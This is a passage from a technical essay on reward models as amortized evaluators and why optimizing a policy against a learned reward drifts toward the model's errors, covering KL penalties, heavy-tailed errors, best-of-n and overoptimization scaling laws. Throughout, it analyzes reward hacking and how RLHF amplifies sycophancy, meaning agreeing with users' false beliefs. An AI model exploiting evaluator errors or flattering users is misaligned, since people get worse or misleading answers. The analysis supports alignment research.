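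The usual defense is to make the network less sensitive to its input. In a 2023 study of adversarial attacks, Gloeckler and colleagues explored efficient forms of regularization that do this. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* notes that these methods lose some posterior accuracy in return for robustness. The noise that Shu and colleagues add to the encoder's input should have a similar effect. They proved that, for an idealized encoder, the noise limits how fast the output can change with the input, and that this limit falls with the square of the noise level. They measured performance on ordinary test images rather than under attack, and suggested adversarial training as a possible replacement for the noise.

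Smoothness also makes an encoder less accurate when the exact posterior changes quickly. An encoder that barely reacts to a shift of 0.05 would resist many attacks, but it would be wrong on ordinary readings from the precise instrument.

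## In what sense is a reward model an amortized evaluator?

The amortization gap is exactly defined for an encoder because every observation has a per-instance optimum. To apply the idea to a reward model, we need to know what evaluating one response separately would involve and what score it would give.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for calling a reward model an amortized evaluator has three premises: evaluating a response can take long deliberation, a reward model learns from past evaluations, and it scores a new response in one pass. All three are roughly true.

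A reward model trained on annotators' choices approximates a fairly quick evaluation, because annotators usually have many pairs to compare. An expert may need hours to check a proof or a long program, but most training labels don't come from checks that long.

Reward models also learn differently from VAE encoders. An encoder is trained on the ELBO, the same quantity that a separate optimization for each input would maximize, but not on the results of such optimizations. A reward model is trained only on the results of evaluation, the annotators' judgments, which makes it closer to neural posterior estimation. In that method, each simulated pair of parameters and data gives only one draw from the posterior, but the network that minimizes the average loss over enough pairs gives the right probabilities. A reward model with enough labels likewise learns how often annotators prefer one response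 to another, provided that the Bradley-Terry model describes their choices.

The usual reward model needs only one forward pass to score a complete response. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that this takes much less computation than generating the response, which requires a pass for every token. Process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, may need several passes or even a tree search. Generative reward models write text before giving a verdict. The prompt for MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, tells the judging model to compare two answers and give a short explanation before naming a winner.

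Even a generative reward model can judge less accurately than its weights allow. *S2J* (2025) reports that such models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve themselves. Rewarding the model for also solving the problem when it judges an answer reduced this "solve-to-judge gap" by 16.2% and improved average performance on four reward-model benchmarks by 5.8%. The shortfall resembles an amortization gap because the same model could have done better with a separate calculation. But solving and judging are different tasks, so the shortfall is not a loss on a single objective, as an amortization gap is.

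### Direct and amortized optimization

Direct optimization computes an answer for the case at hand. A chess program that searches the tree of possible moves does this at every turn, and it can search deeper with more time. Amortized optimization learns a function from past cases and their solutions and applies it to new cases. With unlimited computation, the search would find the best move, but the learned function would only fit its training data as well as possible. A reward model is a learned function trained on annotators' choices, so more computation can bring it closer to those choices, including ones that a careful check would reverse.

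By this definition, nearly all supervised learning is amortized, including spam filters and image classifiers. Calling a reward model amortized in this broad sense is correct but not very informative about reward models in particular.

The boundary between the two kinds of optimization is also unclear. A network might carry out some form of search within a single forward pass, and a language model that reads its own earlier output can work through a problem in steps. A learned function can also approximate a search if it is trained on data the search generates. Developers with unlimited computation would probably generate more data instead of fitting a fixed dataset more closely.

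Some people expect amortized systems to be safer because their behavior should stay close to their training data. One objection is that almost any task can be described as modeling some distribution, so safety still depends on the choice of data. For a reward model, it depends on whether the labels reflect good judgments.

Real systems often combine direct search with amortization. Best-of-n sampling searches directly over n responses but uses an amortized evaluator to choose among them. Reinforcement learning amortizes the search as well by training the policy to produce high-scoring responses on the first attempt.

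*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) distinguishes fully amortized models, which map a problem to a solution without access to the objective, from semi-amortized models, which also use information about the objective. An ordinary reward model is fully amortized, while the refined encoders that Kim and colleagues trained are semi-amortized.

### Three candidates for the per-instance optimum

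One candidate for the target is the score a careful human would give the response after as much checking as it needs. This is the true reward developers care about. The amortization gap would then be the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward, whatever its cause. This target is somewhat vague, because careful people can disagree and there is no obvious point to stop checking.

Another candidate for the per-instance optimum comes from Bayesian statistics, with the reward function R as the hidden variable and the whole preference dataset D as the observation. Bayes' rule gives a posterior p(R | D), and the optimum for a response y to a prompt x is the posterior mean, E[R(x, y) | D]. The mean is the right summary for a developer who wants the highest expected reward, because a policy's expected reward under the posterior equals its expected score under the posterior mean.

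In a VAE, the observation, for example an image, is the evidence about the hidden variable. A reward model takes a response as input, but the response only determines where to evaluate R, and the evidence about people's preferences is in D. A reward model therefore amortizes over responses but not over datasets, so new preference data require new training.

The last candidate is a local fit, the score that the same architecture would give if its weights only had to fit comparisons between similar responses. Kelly and colleagues define their gap at one observation in much the same way. A local fit to preference data needs more than a few labels. With only one labeled pair, the training loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead in score grows, so no finite lead minimizes the loss. The ELBO avoids this problem because its KL term keeps the approximate posterior near the prior.

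An invented example shows how much the choice of target matters. A prompt asks for a proof, and one response is correct but dull while the other reads well but contains an error. Experts with a whole afternoon would prefer the correct proof 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. Annotators with ten minutes would prefer it 75% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.1.

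The dataset contains ten comparisons of this kind, and the correct proof won seven. A local fit to these labels gives a lead of log(7/3) ≈ 0.8. If the lead has the prior N(0, 1) and the rest of the data are uninformative about it, the posterior mean is about 0.6. The trained reward model gives a lead of only 0.2, because the same weights are also fit to many other prompts where annotators preferred the more fluent response. The table shows which errors count as amortization error under each target.

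| Source of error | Size | Careful judgment | Posterior mean | Local fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators have too little time | 1.8 | Amortization | Separate | Separate |
| Chance in the ten labels | 0.3 | Amortization | Separate | Separate |
| Pull toward the prior because data are scarce | 0.2 | Amortization | Separate | Amortization |
| Shared weights and imperfect training | 0.4 | Amortization | Amortization | Amortization |
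| **Amortization gap** | | **2.7** | **0.4** | **0.6** |

These errors all have the same sign here, but in other cases they can partly cancel. If the correct proof had won nine of the ten comparisons, the local fit would have been 2.2, well above the annotators' actual lead of 1.1. We could instead define the local fit using unlimited new labels from the same annotators. The target would then be 1.1, and the effects of scarce data would count as amortization too.

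The example leaves out errors from a wrong preference model. Suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 70% of the time. The score differences r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) always add up to zero, so no set of scores can reproduce these choices. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The posterior mean and the local fit both rely on the Bradley-Terry model, so this error does not count as amortization when either is the target. It resembles the approximation gap of a VAE. If the target is careful judgment, the error counts as amortization whenever careful readers would agree on a ranking.

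The posterior mean is the closest match to the VAE definition, because comparing against it holds the data and the statistical model fixed and isolates the loss caused by using a shared network. Careful judgment matters most in practice, but we can't tell from a gap relative to it whether a better network would help. In the example, removing the error from shared weights and imperfect training would close only 0.4 points of the 2.7-point gap.

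### An inference network inside a reward model

Some reward models contain an actual inference network, so the gap has an exact definition. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, built one for language models with two encoders. The first takes the prompt and outputs a Dirichlet distribution over objective weights w, which are positive and add up to 1. For a prompt that invites a harmful response, the weight on safety should be higher. The second takes the prompt and a response and outputs a Gaussian over semantic features z, such as coherence. A decoder then turns w and z into a score. The ELBO for one labeled pair is

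E_q[log P(chosen preferred to rejected)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) − KL(q(z₁) ‖ p(z₁)) − KL(q(z₂) ‖ p(z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the features of the two responses. We could measure the amortization gap as in a VAE, by keeping the decoder fixed and optimizing these distributions for this pair alone.

Larger encoders could not remove all of this gap, because the ELBO depends on which response the annotator chose and the encoders never receive that label. This part of the gap is a conditioning gap of the kind that Bayer and colleagues studied. In a simpler model, the only hidden variable is the lead of a over b, its prior is N(0, 1), and annotators are evenly split. The best Gaussian for one labeled pair has a mean of about 0.4 if a wins and −0.4 if b wins. An encoder without the label has to use the same mean in both cases, and the best choice, 0, leaves a gap of about 0.1 nats per pair. But a lead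 of 0 is the right prediction when annotators are evenly split, so this part of the gap doesn't mean that the score is wrong.

Liu, Xu and colleagues report that VRM predicted 92.4% of the preferences in a cleaned subset of the UltraFeedback dataset, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. They also trained two policies with PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions, replacing the ordinary reward model with VRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 39.8% to 50.4% for one policy but lowered it from 55.3% to 52.0% for the other. GPT-4 labeled the training data and GPT-4o judged the policies, so these results mostly show agreement with AI judges. Liu, Xu and colleagues did not measure the amortization gap, so the results don't show whether VRM's encoders are close to their per-instance optima.

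The paper's theoretical argument for better generalization is weak. It bounds the error rate on new pairs by the training error plus a penalty of at least √(D/(2N − 1)), where D is the sum of the KL terms over N training pairs. If these terms average 1 nat per pair, the penalty approaches 0.71 as N grows, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

### A posterior over reward functions

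*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a posterior over reward functions for simulated control tasks. Its encoder takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over their reward. It learns from four kinds of simulated feedback, each with its own likelihood: preferences, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. The likelihood for preferences is the Bradley-Terry model applied to the total reward along a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions). Training maximizes the expected log-likelihood of all the feedback minus a KL term, plus a term that keeps the rewards consistent with an estimate of their long-run value.

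MAVRL builds on AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar (2021) developed for demonstrations alone in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that AVRIL can also store its distributions in a table when the number of states is finite. Such a table would give the per-instance comparison for MAVRL. On a 10-by-10 grid where the reward depends only on the state, it would contain 100 means and 100 variances. These would have to be fitted jointly, because a preference between two trajectories constrains only sums of rewards. The amortization gap would be the table's ELBO minus the encoder's.

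Baur and colleagues instead compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples reward functions from the posterior without an encoder. On three small grids, MAVRL took under 5 seconds and MCMC about 155, and MAVRL's policies performed about as well or better. This comparison doesn't measure the gap, because very different posteriors can lead to the same policy. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. MAVRL's objective also isn't exactly an ELBO, since it contains the consistency term and multiplies the KL term by a tuned factor.

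*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) compared AVRIL's posteriors with MCMC samples on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. AVRIL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 89% for the MCMC samples. Bajgar and colleagues explain that AVRIL ties the rewards to a single estimate of their long-run value, which makes its posterior much too narrow. The low coverage reflects AVRIL's total inference error, much of which probably doesn't come from amortization, because a table of separate means and variances trained on the same objective would have the same problem.

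*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies a similar approach to language models and notes that the KL divergence to the true posterior is hard to compute. As with a VAE, measuring the amortization gap doesn't require this divergence.

Errors in the feedback and in the feedback model can also be large. In one of Baur and colleagues' tests, the simulated annotators chose almost at random, but the feedback model assumed they were nearly always right. With preferences alone, the policy's score on one grid fell from 80 to 20, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is approximately optimal. With the other three kinds of feedback added, it was still 90. Nearly random choices also contain little information, so the test combines the effects of a wrong preference model and label noise.

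The posterior-mean target depends heavily on the prior. MAVRL's prior gives every reward an independent N(0, 1) distribution. If the only feedback is preferences and none of the compared trajectories visits a certain state, the exact posterior for the reward in that state is still N(0, 1). If the encoder predicts a high reward there because similar states had high rewards, the difference from N(0, 1) counts as amortization error, even though developers want a reward model to generalize from similar cases. Nearly every response from a language model is new, so this target is useful only if the prior links the rewards of similar responses.

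### Why a program cannot check a new score

The main difference between an encoder and a reward model is that a program can compute the encoder's objective for a new case without human judgment, but not the reward model's. It can compute the ELBO for a new image and use it to refine the encoder's output. The reward model's loss on a new pair of responses depends on which one a person would prefer, so the program can't compute the loss or its gradient until someone makes that judgment.

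Adding an inference network doesn't solve this problem. Without a label, only the KL terms of VRM's ELBO remain. Refining the encoders' output on those terms alone would move it back to the prior and erase everything the encoders had inferred.

Some tasks have an automatic check, such as unit tests for code or a known answer to a math problem. A program can then evaluate each new response separately, but only for the property the check covers, so code that passes its tests may still be unclear or insecure.

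For most other responses, developers need careful judgments to measure the reward model's error. They can collect these for a sample of responses and estimate the average error, but the estimate applies only to responses like those in the sample, and a policy in training keeps changing the kinds of responses it produces.

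## Why does optimizing a policy steer it toward the evaluator's errors?

The response with the highest score tends to be one that the reward model has overrated, even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose the true rewards of a policy's responses follow N(0, 1), and the reward model adds an independent error that also follows N(0, 1). The highest-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.50 but an average true reward of 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and overpays.

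Training a policy against the score has a similar effect. With a KL penalty, we can calculate it exactly.

### The optimum of KL-penalized training

For a single prompt, the KL-penalized objective is E_π[r(y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). To derive its optimum, let s = 1/τ, so that a larger s means stronger optimization, and define the reweighted policy

π_s(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s·r(y)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the average of exp(s·r(y)) under the reference policy and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

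r(y) = τ log(π_s(y) / π_ref(y)) + τ log Z(s)

If we substitute this into the objective, π_ref cancels, and what remains is

τ log Z(s) − τ KL(π ‖ π_s)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when it is zero, so the optimum is π = π_s.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is variational inference. The objective divided by τ is an ELBO with prior π_ref, likelihood exp(r(y)/τ) and posterior π_s. Since one network with shared weights approximates π_s for every prompt, the policy is an amortized inference network with an inference gap. But the target π_s contains all the reward model's errors, so closing this gap can make the responses worse. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating it badly, and a better training algorithm only helps with the second.

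### How fast the error grows

When s increases slightly, a response gains probability if its score is above the current average and loses probability if it is below:

dπ_s(y)/ds = π_s(y) · (r(y) − E_s[r])

Here E_s is an average over responses from π_s. Multiplying both sides by any property g(y) and adding up over all responses gives

d/ds E_s[g] = Cov_s(g, r)

So optimization makes a property more common whenever it is positively correlated with the score among the policy's current responses. Now let v(y) be the true reward and e(y) = r(y) − v(y) the error. Using e and then v as the property gives

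d/ds E_s[e] = Var_s(e) + Cov_s(e, v)

d/ds E_s[v] = Var_s(v) + Cov_s(e, v)

The mean error therefore rises if the errors are unrelated to the true reward, and it rises faster the more the errors vary. If the errors are negatively correlated with the true reward, the mean error still rises unless the covariance is below −Var(e), which requires the true reward to vary more than the error. For example, a reward model that halves every true difference has r = v/2 and e = −v/2. The mean error then falls as s rises, because the policy produces better responses and the reward model underrates them. This does no harm because the reward model still ranks responses correctly.

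The true reward can rise along with the error. It starts to fall when Cov(e, v) drops below −Var(v), where the responses with the largest errors have low enough true reward to outweigh the good ones. Khalaf and colleagues derive a similar condition for soft best-of-n, which picks one of n responses at random but favors those with higher scores. Its mean true reward peaks where the covariance between the true reward and the score's percentile is zero.

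Each of these covariances is computed across responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add to every score for that prompt.

### An example with three kinds of response

Suppose 98.9% of the reference policy's responses are ordinary, with proxy and true rewards of 0. Another 1% are good, with both rewards equal to 2. The last 0.1% are overrated, with a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −2. The table shows the optimal policy for different penalties.

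| Penalty τ | Good responses | Overrated responses | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Mean error | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 0.169 | 0.014 | 0.155 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 27.5% | 1.75 | −0.45 | 2.20 | 1.37 |

The mean proxy reward rises throughout, but the mean true reward peaks near τ = 3.4 and drops below its starting value at about τ = 2.2. Even at the start, when the true reward is rising, 63% of the increase in the proxy reward is error. The reward model is exactly right on 99.9% of the reference policy's responses, so this problem is hard to detect from its average accuracy. Fluri and others proved a related result in 2025, that low training error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is the loss of true reward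 compared with the best policy.

Best-of-n sampling gives very different results from KL-penalized optimization here, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. With n = 170, the mean true reward is 1.07, since a batch usually contains a good response but no overrated one. With n = 1,000, most batches contain an overrated response and the mean falls to −0.53. Best-of-170 is about 3.4 nats from the reference policy. The KL-penalized optimum at that distance has a mean true reward of about −1.1, so policies with the same KL divergence can differ greatly in true reward.

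This doesn't make best-of-n safer in general. If the overrated responses had a proxy reward of 2.1 instead of 6, they would still outrank the good ones, and best-of-n would do exactly as badly. But the KL-penalized policy at τ = 1 would improve from −0.45 to 0.12, because it depends on the size of the scores.

As optimization gets stronger, the true reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues state that for any bounded true reward the curve has at most one turning point, both under best-of-n and under exponential reweighting. That is correct if the true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy reward increases, but not for every true reward. If one response in ten million had the highest proxy reward and a true reward of 4, best-of-n would raise the mean true reward at first, lower it to almost −2 at n = 10,000, and then raise it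 to almost 4 at n = 100 million.

### When a KL limit protects

A response with probability p under the reference policy gets the weight p · exp(r/τ), where r is its score. To make up for the response's rarity, the score has to reach τ log(1/p), which brings the weight to 1. For the overrated responses in the example, log(1/p) is 6.9, so a score of 6 is enough once τ falls to 0.87. Whether a penalty holds back the errors therefore depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the largest errors grow as responses get rarer.

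If the errors are normally distributed, the largest ones grow more slowly than log(1/p), so any KL penalty limits them. If their tail is exponential, they grow in proportion to log(1/p), and only a strong enough penalty works. If the tail is heavier than any exponential, no KL penalty is enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence.

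A policy can raise the mean error by making responses with extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose the error of a response from the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. A new policy matches the reference policy, except that it draws one response in 100,000 from those with errors above a million. Those errors average 1.5 million, so the mean error rises by 15. The KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.0003 nats, and 99.999% of the responses are no better than before. If the errors were normally distributed with variance 1, the same KL divergence could raise the mean error by at most 0.024.

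According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), if rewards are bounded, a policy's mean reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most the largest absolute reward times √(2 KL). The same kind of bound holds for any other bounded property of the responses, including the evaluator's error. If all errors lie between −1 and 1, the mean error can rise by at most 0.14 at a KL of 0.01 nats and by 1.4 at 1 nat. A tight KL limit therefore keeps the mean error from rising much, but it restricts improvement in the true reward in the same way.

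Relaxing the limit is safe only under stronger assumptions. If the error and the true reward are independent, the weight exp(s·r) splits into exp(s·v) · exp(s·e), and the reweighting acts on each separately. The true reward has the same distribution as if the policy had optimized it directly with the same s. The error accounts for part of the KL divergence, half of it if both are normal with equal variance. Kwa and colleagues concluded that with independent, light-tailed errors and an unbounded true reward, the mean true reward grows without limit as the penalty approaches zero. This requires the error's tail to be lighter than every exponential, a condition they state only in a related theorem. If the error exceeds x with probability exp(−x) and the true reward follows N(0, 1), the mean true reward only approaches 1 as τ falls to 1, and below that the objective has no maximum.

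### When errors depend on quality

Independence is unlikely in practice, because features that raise the score wrongly, such as flattery or padding, can also make a response worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop this assumption. They model optimization as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold m. If the true reward and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the mean true reward of the remaining outputs grows roughly as

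m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The numerator, a + c, is the slope of the true reward from the covariance identity. The paper assumes that a is larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive, so the true reward keeps rising as the threshold rises. Without that assumption, the true reward can fall even when neither variable has a heavy tail. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it falls by a quarter of a point for each point the threshold rises.

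Optimization can favor the evaluator's errors even when they are uncorrelated with the true reward. Kwa and colleagues describe a true reward that follows N(0, 1) and an error with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But when the proxy reward, the sum of the two, is very high, almost all of it comes from the error. The average true reward of outputs whose proxy reward passes a threshold therefore stays bounded as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but it should be 1, because an output with a true reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass than one near 0, and so passes far more often.

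If heavy-tailed errors are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a lighter tail, strong selection returns the mean true reward to its level under the reference policy. The result can be much worse if the errors depend on the true reward. In another example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true reward is positive with a mean of 1, and large errors occur mainly when it is near 0. Outputs whose proxy reward exceeds 100 have a mean true reward of about 0.01 with one choice of error tail, and about 0.0001 with a lighter one. A lighter error tail therefore isn't always better when errors depend on the true reward. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm.

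Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores were roughly normal. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only extremely improbable ones. Using the best one for 1% of responses would raise the mean score by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If they are, heavy tails can't explain the decline in true reward that researchers find under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect the decline comes from dependence between error and quality.

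### Errors that are harmless or helpful

Training would end at the reweighted policy π_s if it found the exact optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studied the path training takes instead, and found that some errors do no harm or even help.

Most training algorithms for language models are policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above average. Shang and colleagues analyzed a simplified version with one prompt, exact gradients, no KL penalty and a policy that computes its probabilities from one adjustable number, or logit, per response. Each logit changes at the rate

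π(y) · (r(y) − E_π[r])

In the exact optimum, the corresponding rate as s increases has no factor π(y). With this factor, a rare response gains very little even if its score is very high. It follows that the mean true reward changes at the rate

Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − E_π[r]) · (v(y) − E_π[v])

which is the covariance from before, but with squared probabilities as weights.

This makes a large difference in the example with three kinds of response. If we treat each kind as a single response, the good one's logit initially grows more than three times as fast as the overrated one's (0.020 versus 0.006). In a rough numerical calculation, the mean true reward climbs above 1.9 before the policy shifts to the overrated response, whereas under the KL-penalized optimum it never exceeds 0.024. Stopping early would avoid nearly all the harm here, but with enough training the mean true reward still falls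 to −2.

Shang and colleagues identify two kinds of harmless error. The first is a wrong score below the policy's initial average. A response with such a score generally loses probability, so the error does no harm unless that response was actually the best one. The second is a wrong score for a response that the initial policy almost never produces. The guarantee for this second kind weakens quickly as training gets longer, because the response's initial probability has to be exponentially small in the training time.

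An error is helpful if it gives a low score to a mediocre response that would otherwise slow training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1, and the policy is initially much more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one. With correct rewards, the policy first puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre response. The average reward is then about 0.8 and the best response is very rare, so its logit barely grows. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. For the same reason, a bad response with a mediocre score can slow training even if its score is too low for the policy to settle on it.

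They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other for the model before this training, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work.

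These categories are harder to use for predicting which reward model will train the best policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that ignores mistakes about responses scoring below the policy's average. This version usually predicted the policy's improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help. So the theory shows that counting errors is a poor way to judge a reward model, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable alternative.

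### Predicting the direction of drift

The covariance identity applies to any property of a response, so it can also predict how a policy's behavior will change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used it to study sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the exact KL-penalized optimum,

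change in the rate of agreement = Cov_ref(g, exp(s·r)) / Z(s)

Under weak optimization this is approximately s · Cov_ref(g, r), so agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average score than the others. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the reward gap. Under strong optimization the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses correct the user and score 0. Of the half that agree, 99% score −1 and 1% score 6. The agreement rate falls from 50% to 45% at τ = 4, but rises to 81% at τ = 1.

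Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the preference data. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' choices and there are enough data, the gap equals the average log-odds that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when annotators choose agreement most of the time. For example, if they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds is −0.09, so the reward model favors correction on average.

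To measure the gap, they added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-n, which avoids the complications of training, with a second language model. As n grew, this second model became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. This tests the direction of the change but not its size. A PPO-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than the version before PPO. That result is consistent with the theory but is a weaker test, because it isn't split by the sign of the gap.

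A reward model that favors agreement may be reproducing its annotators' preferences correctly, so a larger network trained on the same choices would favor it too. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty from the score of each agreeing response. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is

τ log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(s·r) over agreeing and correcting responses. In the example above, the penalty at τ = 1 would be 1.48 points, which returns the rate of agreement to 50%. They derived this correction but did not test it. It requires a detector of agreement, which would usually be another learned model, and a policy trained against the corrected score could exploit the detector's errors as well.

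## How large do a reward model's errors become under optimization?

Theory can predict the direction in which optimization moves a policy, but only experiments can show how large the resulting errors are. Measuring them requires the true reward of many responses at many stages of optimization, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

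### A reward model in place of the human

This "gold" model has 6 billion parameters, and its score counts as the true reward. Gao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to the same prompt and always labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO (in most runs without a KL penalty) or best-of-n sampling. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

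As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

A gold model can also be wrong. For the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned the right answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer.

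The gold and proxy models also come from the same GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If both models overrate the same responses, those errors count as true reward in the experiment. The experiment doesn't cover mistakes by human annotators either, so the total error relative to what people want could be larger than the measured error.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

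Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy to the optimized one. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. A larger b means that the gains turn into losses sooner.

For best-of-n, the slope of R is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which best-of-n reaches at n ≈ 1,400. At n = 60,000 the score is still 1.16, and bringing it back to zero would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. Best-of-n rarely gets far past its peak because the KL divergence grows only with log n.

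For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

The gold score at this peak is b·e^(a/b − 1), and it returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out, at d = e^(a/b). For example, with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 (20 nats) and returns to zero at d = 12.2 (148 nats). PPO has no equivalent of the log n limit, and without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

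Neither formula comes from theory. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, but it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning must be wrong near d = 0, because its slope becomes infinite there. The alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so there is no equally reliable formula for the error, which is the proxy score minus the gold score.

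### What makes the errors larger or smaller

Under both methods, b fell roughly logarithmically as the proxy's number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size. Under the formula, a modest change in b has a large effect. If b falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in the invented example, the peak moves from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and its gold score rises from 1.8 to 3.1.

More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. The loss on held-out comparisons, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different ones. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with equal held-out loss withstand optimization equally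 well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for a large and a small policy, though this comparison covers only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with better responses than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

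Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction for replacing the proxy during training. Suppose developers train a new proxy on fresh labels for each of k rounds, and each round covers a distance d/k. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

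k · (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

which is b·d·log k higher than with a single proxy. This can't hold for every k, because the predicted gain would grow without limit as the rounds became shorter.

### Comparing methods by KL divergence

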